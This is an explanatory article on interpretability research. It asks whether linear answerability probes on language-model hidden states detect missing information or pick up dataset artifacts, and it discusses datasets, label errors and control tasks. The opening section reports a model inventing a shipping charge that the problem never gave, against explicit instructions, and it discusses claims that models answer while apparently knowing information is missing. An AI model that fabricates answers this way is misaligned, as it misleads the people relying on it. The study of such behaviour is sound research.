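# Whether answerability probes detect missing information or dataset artifacts

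## What an answerability probe is and what it is claimed to show

An answerability probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to predict whether the information supplied is enough to answer a given question. Such probes often score well even on questions that the model itself answers with made-up information, and several papers conclude that the model detects that information is missing but answers anyway. The score alone does not establish this, because a probe can also succeed when answerable and unanswerable questions in a dataset differ in wording, or when the model is already likely to refuse.

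*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of a model inventing missing information. A maths problem asks how much a buyer saves by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement. The model added a $9.99 shipping and handling charge that appears nowhere in the problem, and gave 6 as its final answer. The prompt included instructions to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on 17% to 54% of problems of this sort.

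Most probing work uses a simpler setting, a passage followed by a question. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, give an example from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The passage places Norman architecture in England after the Anglo-Saxon period and before the Early Gothic. The question is which type of architecture came after Early Gothic, but the passage doesn't mention any later style.

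### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), so a vector that at first represented one token comes to hold a good deal of information about the surrounding text. The vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$ is the hidden state $h_{\ell,p}$. In Llama-3-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers, so a researcher can choose from 6,400 hidden states for a 200-token prompt.

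Most hidden states are useless for probing answerability. In a model where each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, the hidden state over the word "Gothic" in the passage cannot reflect a question that comes later. Researchers therefore take states from the end of the prompt or the start of the reply, once the model has processed both passage and question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt. Lavi and colleagues search over the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction and select layers near the middle of the model. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) uses the last layer at the first generated token. This last choice affects how to interpret the results. The model converts its last-layer state more or less directly into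 probabilities for the next word, so the probe's input is closely tied to what the model is about to output.

### Building the probe

An answerability probe is built from a set of prompts labelled $y=1$ if the question is unanswerable and $y=0$ if it is answerable. A question counts as unanswerable if nobody could derive its answer from the information supplied. The label comes from the dataset, not from the model's reply. The researcher runs the model once over each prompt, without changing the model, and saves the hidden state at the chosen layer and position. The researcher then usually standardises the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardised state is written $\tilde h$.

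Logistic regression is the commonest probe. It has one weight for each coordinate, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$, and it turns a state into a probability that the question is unanswerable:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}\tilde h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

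The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probe gives the true label a lower probability. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on 800 examples, while their models' hidden states contain at least 4,096 numbers. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model encodes answerability, and only the score on new questions is informative. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists such memorisation and surface patterns in the text among the ways a probe can succeed even when the model encodes nothing relevant.

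The other common probe is simpler. It takes the average hidden state of $M$ unanswerable examples, subtracts the average of $N$ answerable ones, and scores a new state by how far it points along the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i, \qquad s(h)=\frac{h^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This difference-of-means direction is computed without optimisation, so it is less likely to overfit a small sample. It can still pick up quirks of the whole dataset. If the unanswerable questions are longer on average and the hidden states reflect length, then $v$ will partly reflect length too.

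Either method produces a score, and a threshold determines whether that score classifies a question as answerable or unanswerable. For logistic regression, the default is $p>0.5$. Lavi and colleagues use separate validation examples to choose the threshold that brings the share of unanswerable questions caught as close as possible to 1 and the share of answerable questions wrongly flagged as close as possible to 0.

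Papers report the result in one of three ways. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of questions flagged as unanswerable that really are, with recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Both figures depend on the threshold and on the mix of questions in the test set. AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one, depends on neither. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Researchers tend to prefer AUROC when one class is much larger than the other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, prefers it for a probe whose positive cases made up 17% of the data in one model and 28% in the other.

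### The 2023 experiment

Later papers keep returning to an experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues. They used three instruction-tuned models that are now old, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs). For Natural Questions and MuSiQue, the researchers made the unanswerable cases by replacing the right paragraph with a similar but unhelpful one. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples and tested it on several thousand others.

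The table gives F1 in percent, with "unanswerable" as the positive label. The prompt did not mention that the answer might be missing. "Own replies" scores the model by whether it declined to answer. The last row follows from the class counts in the test sets.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl, probe | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, own replies | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
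| Flan-UL2, probe | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Flan-UL2, own replies | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| OPT-IML, probe | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| OPT-IML, own replies | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Always saying "unanswerable" | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The probes identified unanswerable questions much better than the models' own replies did. Flan-T5-xxl's F1 of 5.7 on Natural Questions means that it declined only about 3% of the unanswerable questions, assuming that most of its few refusals were right. The probe flagged the great majority of the same questions, so it cannot simply have been predicting the model's reply.

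The last row makes the probes' results somewhat less impressive. About 69% of the Natural Questions test items are unanswerable, so a rule that always answers "unanswerable" scores 81.6. The probes beat that rule by four to six points on Natural Questions, compared with 16 to 24 on SQuAD and 18 to 21 on MuSiQue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, since they were trained on balanced data and had no reason to favour one verdict. Slobodkin and colleagues instead compared their probes with classifiers on the first layer, and the probes scored much higher.

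They also tested the models without a probe, by telling them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. On SQuAD, the F1 of the models' own replies rose to between 85.4 and 92.3, slightly above the probe's F1 under the ordinary prompt for all three models. This is arguably better evidence of ability than the probe result, because it shows that the models could separate answerable from unanswerable questions in their replies, which they mostly didn't do under the ordinary prompt. It doesn't show what they based that separation on.

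The basic finding has held up on newer models. Lavi and colleagues report F1 scores of 75.9 to 96.4 for their direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six datasets in six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and got an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 when they tested each probe on the dataset it was trained on. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of it comes from models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. It is unknown how far the finding holds for the largest commercial systems.

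### What the score measures and what people infer from it

An answerability probe shows only that a linear function of the hidden state predicts the dataset's label on new questions from the same dataset. Researchers differ a lot in how far they go from this result to the inference that the model has detected that something is missing. Kamiński and colleagues describe their results as claims about decoding, not about causes. Du and Hu (2026) write in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* that a model "knows", but define this as shorthand for a signal that a linear probe can find before the model starts its reply. They add that the model need not use this signal. Slobodkin and colleagues report strong indications that models encode answerability. Liu and colleagues go furthest, claiming in their title that models err knowingly.

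Their evidence for the strong claim has two weaknesses. Their probe averages its predictions over the tokens of the model's written reasoning, and its accuracy mostly exceeds 0.8 by the end of that reasoning. By then the model may already have written that the problem lacks information, as it does in one of the transcripts they print, so the probe could be detecting those words. They also interrupted the models midway and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models often explained it correctly, but the request itself says that the question is unanswerable, so it tests whether a model can find a flaw when told there is one.

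A more general limit applies to every probe. The hidden state at the end of a prompt is a fixed function of the prompt, $h=f(x)$, so it cannot hold more information about the label than the prompt does. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

$$I(h;y)\le I(x;y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's layers can make information easier to extract. Whether a passage answers a question depends on how the two texts relate, which simple word counts don't capture. If a linear probe can recover that relation from a hidden state, the model has done substantial computation to make it accessible. But the question's length, topic and phrasing may also be recoverable from the hidden state, so a high score does not show whether the probe relies on the relation or on one of these other features.

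*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, treats a successful probe as evidence that the model's state carries correlational information about a property. This does not establish that the model uses the information. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) makes this distinction for grammar. A model can only use a property that its states encode, but a probe can extract a property that the model never uses.

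### Missing information, artifact or coming abstention

The same high score has three possible explanations. In the most interesting one, the model compares what the question requires with what it has been given, and the probe detects the result. If this is right, adding a sentence to the Norman passage that names the style that followed Early Gothic should lower the probe's score, even though the question is unchanged. Adding a sentence about the shape of Norman windows should not change the score.

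The probe may instead detect a dataset artifact, a property that correlates with the label only because of how the dataset was built. SelfAware, a dataset common in this field, contrasts questions like "Did we invent math or discover it?" with factual questions from other sources. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that the words of the question alone predict most of what a probe predicts on this dataset. A probe could score very well on such data by responding to philosophical vocabulary, even if the model does not represent that information is missing. If so, its score should fall towards chance when answerable and unanswerable questions share their wording, or when a new dataset has different cues.

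The probe may instead detect a coming abstention. A model can tend towards declining a question but still answer it, and that tendency may come from missing information or from anything else that went with refusals in training, such as a sensitive topic or odd phrasing. There is slight evidence for this in the 2023 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, who had Flan-UL2 keep its three most probable replies to each SQuAD question and gave it credit if any of them was an abstention. Its F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4. Abstentions therefore often ranked just below the top answer, where a last-layer probe is well placed to detect them. When the researchers plotted the hidden states, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered anyway seemed to fall between the answerable ones and those it had declined. They interpreted this as uncertainty in the model, but a partial tendency to refuse would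 produce the same pattern.

The method can also favour this explanation because Lavi and colleagues choose the layer and position of their direction by testing which candidate most raises the probability that the reply begins with "unanswerable".

The explanation may differ between probes. A single probe's weight vector can also combine the signals behind several explanations, in proportions that vary with the dataset, the layer and the prompt.

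### What can be missing

The missing-information explanation also depends on what is missing, and the literature uses "unanswerable" for different things. The clearest case is information missing from the context, where anyone can check the label by reading the text. A passage may stop too early, a maths problem may lack a quantity, or a user may forget a detail. *StateAlign* (2026), which concerns assistants that call software tools, rewrites requests to leave out such a detail. One of its examples asks for tomorrow's weather in Lyon for a cycling trip, and the rewrite must drop the city and keep the rest.

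When the missing information is a fact that a model never learned, the label for a question depends on the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports internal directions that track whether a model recognises an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three models on 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA, and they answered 11 to 21% correctly. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). A researcher probing for this kind of gap therefore has to label the questions separately for each model.

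Some questions have no settled answer because they concern the future, an unsolved problem or a matter of opinion, and no passage would supply one. Du and Hu study another kind of unanswerable question, in which no information is missing. For example, a request for $\cot(-540^\circ)$ is complete, but the value is undefined. Even a perfect detector of such requests would therefore not be detecting missing information.

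Wagner tested whether a probe trained on one of these kinds also detects another. In five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, he trained a direction to separate SelfAware questions that the model answered correctly from questions with no settled answer, leaving out the factual questions that the model got wrong. When he then scored the omitted questions, they landed among the correctly answered ones, and the direction separated them from the unsettled ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. So a probe trained on SelfAware does not flag facts that the model lacks. The model may represent a missing fact differently from a question with no settled answer. The probe may just as well be responding to how the question looks, since a factual question can look the same whether or not the model has the answer.

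## Cues that give unanswerable questions away

Dataset builders usually get unanswerable questions by writing questions that a passage doesn't answer, pairing real questions with the wrong passages, or collecting questions that nobody can answer. Each method changes something besides answerability. A crowdworker may add the word "never" to make a question unanswerable, and a randomly chosen passage may be unrelated to the question. A classifier can use any such difference between answerable and unanswerable questions as a cue.

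### What a cue is worth

An invented example shows how far a single cue can go. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions, and the word "exactly" appears in 700 of the unanswerable ones and 200 of the answerable ones. A rule that flags every question containing "exactly" gets 700 unanswerable and 800 answerable questions right:

$$\frac{700+800}{2000}=75\%$$

Suppose another test set has "exactly" in 450 questions of each class. The same rule gets 450 unanswerable and 550 answerable questions right, which is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%.

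Real datasets can contain many cues, and a linear probe adds up the evidence from all of them. If three cues occurred independently of one another at the frequencies in the example, a rule that flags any question with at least two of them would be right 84% of the time. So a probe can reach a respectable score even if every cue is fairly weak on its own. A reliable but rare cue adds much less. If a word appeared in 9% of unanswerable questions and never in answerable ones, flagging the questions that contain it would raise accuracy from 50% to only 54.5%.

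Balancing the test set removes only the cues that someone thought of. A probe may also score low on a balanced test set even though the hidden states reflect whether the answer is there, because it learned to rely mostly on an easy cue in its training data. To test for this, the researcher has to balance the training data as well.

### Questions written to be unanswerable

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, names two cues that could give an unanswerable question away. A count of shared words would expose a question that had nothing to do with its passage. A check of the answer type would also work if, for example, the question asked for a company and the passage mentioned none. To block both cues, the researchers told crowdworkers to refer to things in the passage and to make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer. One passage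 mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the passage doesn't give, and the name of the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

Their comparison with automatic methods suggests that these precautions helped. The best of their 2018 models reached an F1 of 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a correct abstention gets full marks. The same type of model reached 83.0 when the unanswerable items paired a question with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when a program made them by swapping names and numbers or substituting antonyms.

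The crowdworkers still had to change something. Rajpurkar and colleagues took 100 unanswerable questions at random and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| What the worker did | Questions out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added or removed a negation | 9 | Asks which pharmacy functions have never been outsourced, when the passage describes outsourcing |
| Used an antonym | 20 | Asks what made rainforests decline, when the passage says what let them spread |
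| Swapped a name, number or date | 21 | Asks about a fourth assessment report, when the passage compares figures with the third |
| Asked for something the passage rules out | 15 | Asks what a broadcaster gave away unconditionally, when its offer had a condition |
| Set a condition that nothing meets | 4 | Asks after which battle an army left a city for good, when it came back |
| Asked for something else the passage leaves out | 24 | Asks who discovered the plague bacterium, when the passage says only who tied it to the Black Death |
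| Wrote a question that the passage does answer | 7 | |

Negation is the easiest of these cues to detect. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, counted negations in the training questions of SQuAD 2.0. They found that 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, compared with 33% of all training questions.

Sen and Saffari also found that this cue can make a model appear to understand negation. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each of five question-answering datasets, and then negated every test question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A model that understands negation should stop giving the old answer. The models trained on the other four datasets mostly kept giving it, retaining 48% to 94% of their original F1, while the model trained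 on SQuAD 2.0 retained less than 3%. Sen and Saffari think that this model had learned to treat negated questions as unanswerable, which the counts make plausible. But negation can explain only a small part of a high score on SQuAD 2.0 itself. If about 9% of unanswerable questions have this cue, it can add at most the four or five points calculated above.

Researchers can measure the combined effect of all the cues in the wording by training a classifier on the question alone. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, did this with BERT on three datasets and compared it with the best question-answering systems they could get, which also saw the document. TyDi QA, like Natural Questions, contains questions from people who wanted to know the answer. The figures are percentages of questions correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable.

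| | Always the commonest label | Question only | Question and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |

The wording of SQuAD 2.0 questions therefore reveals a little about whether they are answerable, but not much. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) report that linear probes on Gemma 2, an open-weight model, reach 85% to 90% accuracy on this dataset. Most of the improvement of 22 to 27 points over BERT probably comes from the passage, unless the hidden states expose cues in the wording that BERT missed.

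A probe that depends on the passage may still rely on a shallow cue, such as word overlap. When a worker replaces "third" with "fourth" in a question, the new word may not occur in the passage, and a simple count of shared words would detect its absence. Sen and Saffari measured the share of each question's words that also occur in the passage. More of their models answered the answerable questions correctly when that share was high, and more correctly abstained on the unanswerable ones when it was low. A question-only classifier cannot exploit this cue, because doing so requires comparing the question with the passage.

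Word overlap can be called an artifact because it doesn't always match answerability. The question about the 1937 treaty repeats the passage's words but has no answer there, while a paraphrased question may share almost no words with a passage that answers it. But if a question asks about the fourth report and the passage discusses only the third, noticing that "fourth" is absent comes close to noticing what is missing.

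Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested a SQuAD-trained BERT-Large on simple questions about single sentences. For example, the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes" doesn't answer the question "When was the arrest?" The model's F1 was 78.4 on the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 but 28.5 on the simple unanswerable ones, and only 20.8 when the sentence contained a time or place that could serve as a wrong answer. High word overlap may have misled the model, since the simple questions tend to repeat the sentence's main word, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

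The failure seems to come largely from the training data. Sulem and colleagues first trained the same model on MNLI, sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the other, and then on SQuAD 2.0. Its F1 rose to 75.6 on the simple questions and 46.4 on those with a tempting wrong answer. So BERT-Large could learn to spot most of the simple gaps, but it hadn't learned to from SQuAD 2.0 alone. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports that models had passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, while those in Natural Questions and TyDi QA remained hard.

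Some partial-input results are weaker evidence of dataset artifacts than they seem. When Sen and Saffari deleted every word of the question, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 still had an F1 of 49.5, compared with its normal 75.6. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains would score 50.1. The result shows that the model mostly abstains when it sees no question, which is reasonable.

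In SQuAD 2.0, an article's topic can also hint that a question is answerable, depending on how researchers split the data. Of the 442 articles in the training set, 157 have no unanswerable questions, so a probe can learn to associate their topics with the answerable label. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed such articles from the development and test sets, so a probe tested there, as in the 2023 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, gains nothing from having learned those topics. The cue would return if a researcher drew both training and test examples from the original training set.

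### Passages swapped under the question

Keeping a real question and changing the passage takes less work. The simplest method is to pick a passage at random, but this leaves a very strong cue, because the passage is usually unrelated to the question. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained the language model T5-XL on answerable questions and on questions with random passages, for which the right output was "unanswerable". The model abstained on 98.0% of new random pairs, but on only 1.1% of pairs in which ChatGPT had written the passage to discuss the question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, for example, the ChatGPT passage praises the actor but never names him.

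The model had evidently learned to recognise a change of subject, and its 98% result had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was present. The experiment measured a model's replies after training rather than a probe, but a probe trained on random pairs could use the same cue.

Adding unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions to the training data raised abstention on the related passages to 99.9%. However, every test passage of this kind was unanswerable, so a model that abstained on anything written by ChatGPT would have done just as well. A fair test would include passages in the same style that contain the answer.

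Many probing papers use versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that don't pair unanswerable questions with random passages. Slobodkin and colleagues made these versions with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For each unanswerable item in Natural Questions, they took the paragraph in the same article whose vector was closest to the question's, leaving out the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer. Lavi and colleagues use the same data and give an example in which the question is when the NBA, the American basketball league, added the three-point line, and the passage is about a soccer league that also used one.

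This removes the change of subject, but the passages for the two classes are now chosen in different ways. An annotator chose the answerable passage because it contains the answer, while the unanswerable passage was selected by a score of its similarity to the question. The replacement will tend to share fewer words with the question if the right paragraph is usually also the most similar one, but it may share more if annotators often picked paragraphs phrased quite differently from the question. Passage length may also differ. A researcher can measure word overlap and length before training any probe.

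The questions may also differ between the classes. The Natural Questions test set has 3,489 answerable and 7,719 unanswerable items. Even if every answerable question also appears with a wrong passage, at least 4,230 unanswerable items use a question that never appears as answerable. Wording is a strong cue in the original Natural Questions, where BERT scored 72.7% from the question alone. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 unanswerable items from that dataset and found that 20 weren't questions but searches, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Asai and Choi examined 50 items that both of their systems had classified correctly. About a third were vague or invalid. Others asked "which of the following" without giving a list, or wanted a ranking such as the top ten air defence systems. If questions like these make up many of the 4,230, a probe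 could learn to flag badly formed questions.

MuSiQue may have a different cue, because each step of a question has its own paragraph. The right paragraphs usually share a name, since the answer to one step is the subject of the next. Replacing a paragraph can break that link, so the number of names that occur in more than one paragraph might predict the label fairly well. Lavi and colleagues print an answerable example that asks in which county Ye Rongguang was born. One paragraph says he was born in Wenzhou, and the other describes a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. "Wenzhou" links the paragraphs, although the printed text doesn't strictly establish that he was born in Yongjia County.

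BoolQ_3L applies passage swapping to yes/no questions. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, started from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions with passages that answer them. They matched each question in a random half of BoolQ with the passage from the dataset that shared the most nouns and verbs with it, and they also kept the original pairs. The questions in that half therefore appear as both answerable and unanswerable, and Sulem and colleagues argue that the question alone cannot reveal the label. This is an advantage over SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions.

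The pairing of question and passage can still give an unanswerable item away. Two annotators checked 100 unanswerable items from the training set and 100 from the development set. They judged the passage unrelated to the question in 33% and 40% of the training items, and in 43% and 63% of the development items. In those cases, a probe could succeed by detecting a change of subject, the cue that let T5-XL reach 98%. Choosing the passage that shares the most words with the question may also favour long passages, because they contain more words to match. Heindrich and colleagues add that this method captures only one type of unanswerability.

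The first results on BoolQ_3L don't show how strong these cues are. A BERT-Large classifier choosing among "yes", "no" and "I don't know" got 33.6% of the development items right. Always answering "yes" would have got roughly 41%, so the classifier had failed to learn even the simplest pattern in the data.

### Questions from different sources

SelfAware has no passages, and its two classes come from different sources. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), which introduced the dataset, collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. The 2,337 answerable questions came from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which are standard collections of factual questions.

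The researchers reduced the difference in topic by choosing the factual questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. But a question about the nature of mathematics and a quiz question about a mathematician can be close in meaning and still be worded very differently. Forum users write "would you rather" and "why do we", while quiz writers ask for a name or a date. Since every unanswerable question comes from one kind of source and every answerable question from another, any difference in style between the sources also distinguishes the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, and adding more questions from the same sources wouldn't change that.

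Time can produce the same kind of cue. In ConfabQA, for example, a year after the model's training cutoff can give a question away.

### Templates

Researchers can control wording much more tightly by generating questions from a template. Heindrich and colleagues made two datasets this way to test how well probes work on new material. In one, each prompt defines two variables and ends with an expression to compute. A prompt that defines $n=53$ and $v=90$ and ends with $n/v$ is solvable. One that defines $n=17$ and $u=38$ and ends with $n\times t$ is unsolvable because it doesn't give the value of $t$.

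In these equations, the label depends on missing information and not on topic or style. But a trivial check also gives the right label, because a problem is unsolvable if its last line contains a letter that hasn't appeared before. A language model may well make this check by comparing letters, without any general representation of missing information. If so, high accuracy on these equations would tell us little about passages where no single letter stands for the missing fact.

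In the other dataset, the prompt says that someone is a great actor and asks whether the model knows their age. The answerable version names Gerard Butler and the unanswerable one names Tania Scott. Everything else in the sentence can stay the same, so only the name distinguishes the two versions. This makes the cue easy to identify, but it also lets a probe succeed by separating famous names from unfamiliar ones. A model may recognise an actor's name without knowing their age, and the template labels all such cases as answerable.

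### Wrong labels

Construction methods also produce labelling errors. In the hand check of SQuAD 2.0, 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions had an answer in the passage. If that rate held for the whole class and all the answerable labels were right, a perfect detector of missing information would score 96.5% on a balanced test set, because its correct answers on the mislabelled items would be marked wrong. A probe that scored clearly higher would have to be using something that predicts the label even where the label is wrong. This ceiling is approximate because the 7% comes from a small sample.

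Answerable labels can be wrong too. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that its annotators marked 13% of BoolQ-X questions that already had a "yes" or "no" answer as unanswerable. One asks whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage never mentions Australia. If BoolQ has such errors throughout, BoolQ_3L inherits them, and a probe that correctly classifies these questions as unanswerable is marked wrong. Asai and Choi found that pairs of annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a question in Natural Questions was answerable.

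Lavi and colleagues checked how much of this shows up in a probe's mistakes. They looked for the reason for each error in 100 questions that their difference-of-means direction had misclassified. The sample had 50 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from Natural Questions, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones.

| Reason for the error | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
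| The direction was wrong | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The passage contains the answer, but not clearly as an answer to this question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Bad grammar made the question unclear | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage made sense only with the article's title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Lavi and colleagues conclude that many of the errors come from ambiguous inputs or dataset limitations. That is true of Natural Questions, where the direction itself was at fault in only 19 of 50 cases, but on SQuAD 2.0 it was at fault in about two thirds. These 53 failures would be a good place to look for cues. If the direction mostly missed unanswerable questions that share many words with their passage, and mostly flagged answerable ones that share few, it would probably be tracking word overlap.

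The sample contains only the direction's errors, where wrong labels are more common than in the rest of the data, so the 26 wrong labels don't mean that 26% of the data is mislabelled. Correcting labels throughout the data might not raise the direction's score by much, because some of the questions it classified "correctly" must also have wrong labels, and those now count as successes. Checking errors alone can only make a probe look better, so a fair estimate would also need a hand-checked sample of its successes.

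## What the text alone predicts, and what control tasks rule out

A probe trained on data with such cues can score well without detecting missing information. The most direct check is a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words of the prompt but no hidden state. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden state adds anything to those words. Researchers also use control tasks, which mainly test whether a probe has memorised its training data.

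### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when much probing work was about grammar. A typical probe predicted a word's part of speech from its hidden state. A high score could mean that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Because the same words recur throughout a corpus, it could also mean that the probe learned a list in which "cat" is a noun and "sing" is a verb, and used the hidden state only to identify the word.

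A control task measures how well the probe can learn a list of this kind when the list is meaningless:

1. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real task. "Cat" might become a preposition.
2. Every occurrence of a word, in training and test sentences alike, gets that word's random tag.
3. The researcher trains a probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
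4. The probe's accuracy on new sentences, which contain mostly familiar words, is the control score.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only predict them by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose one probe gets 97% on the real tags and 93% on the random ones. Its selectivity is 4 points, and since it can learn almost any list, its 97% is little evidence about the hidden states. A simpler probe with 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, which is better evidence that the hidden states themselves group words by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with an extra layer, which is a reason to use linear ones.

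### Control tasks for whole prompts

This procedure doesn't carry over directly to answerability, because the label belongs to a whole prompt and prompts rarely recur. If a researcher gives every prompt a random label, nothing in the training data can predict the labels of new prompts. The control probe then gets about 50% however much it has memorised, so selectivity is just the real accuracy minus about 50 points. Testing the answerability probe on new questions already shows that it didn't merely memorise individual prompts.

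Random labels are still useful for measuring the effect of choosing a layer. Researchers often report only a probe's best layer, and the best of many probes will score slightly above chance even if none of them has found a real signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shuffled the labels in a dataset and compared the best layer's probe with a classifier on the question's words. The probe scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average, and more than 1.3 points higher in one run in twenty. A reported advantage of about one point over a text baseline therefore means very little.

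For a control task to test more than this, its random labels must be assigned to something that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses position. Its probe uses the hidden state at one token of a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying that state into a second run, in which the model must answer immediately, produces the right answer. Each label belongs to a single state rather than a prompt, but the problem is similar. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the reasoning is.

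One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting position. Another control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 30% of the states at position 12 were labeled successes, 30% still are, but they now belong to random questions. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
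|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Average selectivity against the shuffled labels is 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of the probes' success. The one clear failure was Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes. Its AUROC was only 0.524, slightly below its score with one random label for each position.

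The shuffling method would suit answerability well, with a suspected cue in place of position. In the invented dataset, "exactly" appears in 700 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 200 of 1,000 answerable ones, so a probe that detects only this word gets 75% accuracy. If every prompt gets a random label, the control probe gets about 50%, and the real probe has an impressive selectivity of 25 points. If the researcher instead shuffles the real labels among the 900 questions that contain "exactly", and separately among the 1,100 that don't, the first group still has 700 "unanswerable" labels and the second still has 300. A control probe that detects the word then also gets 75%, and selectivity falls to zero.

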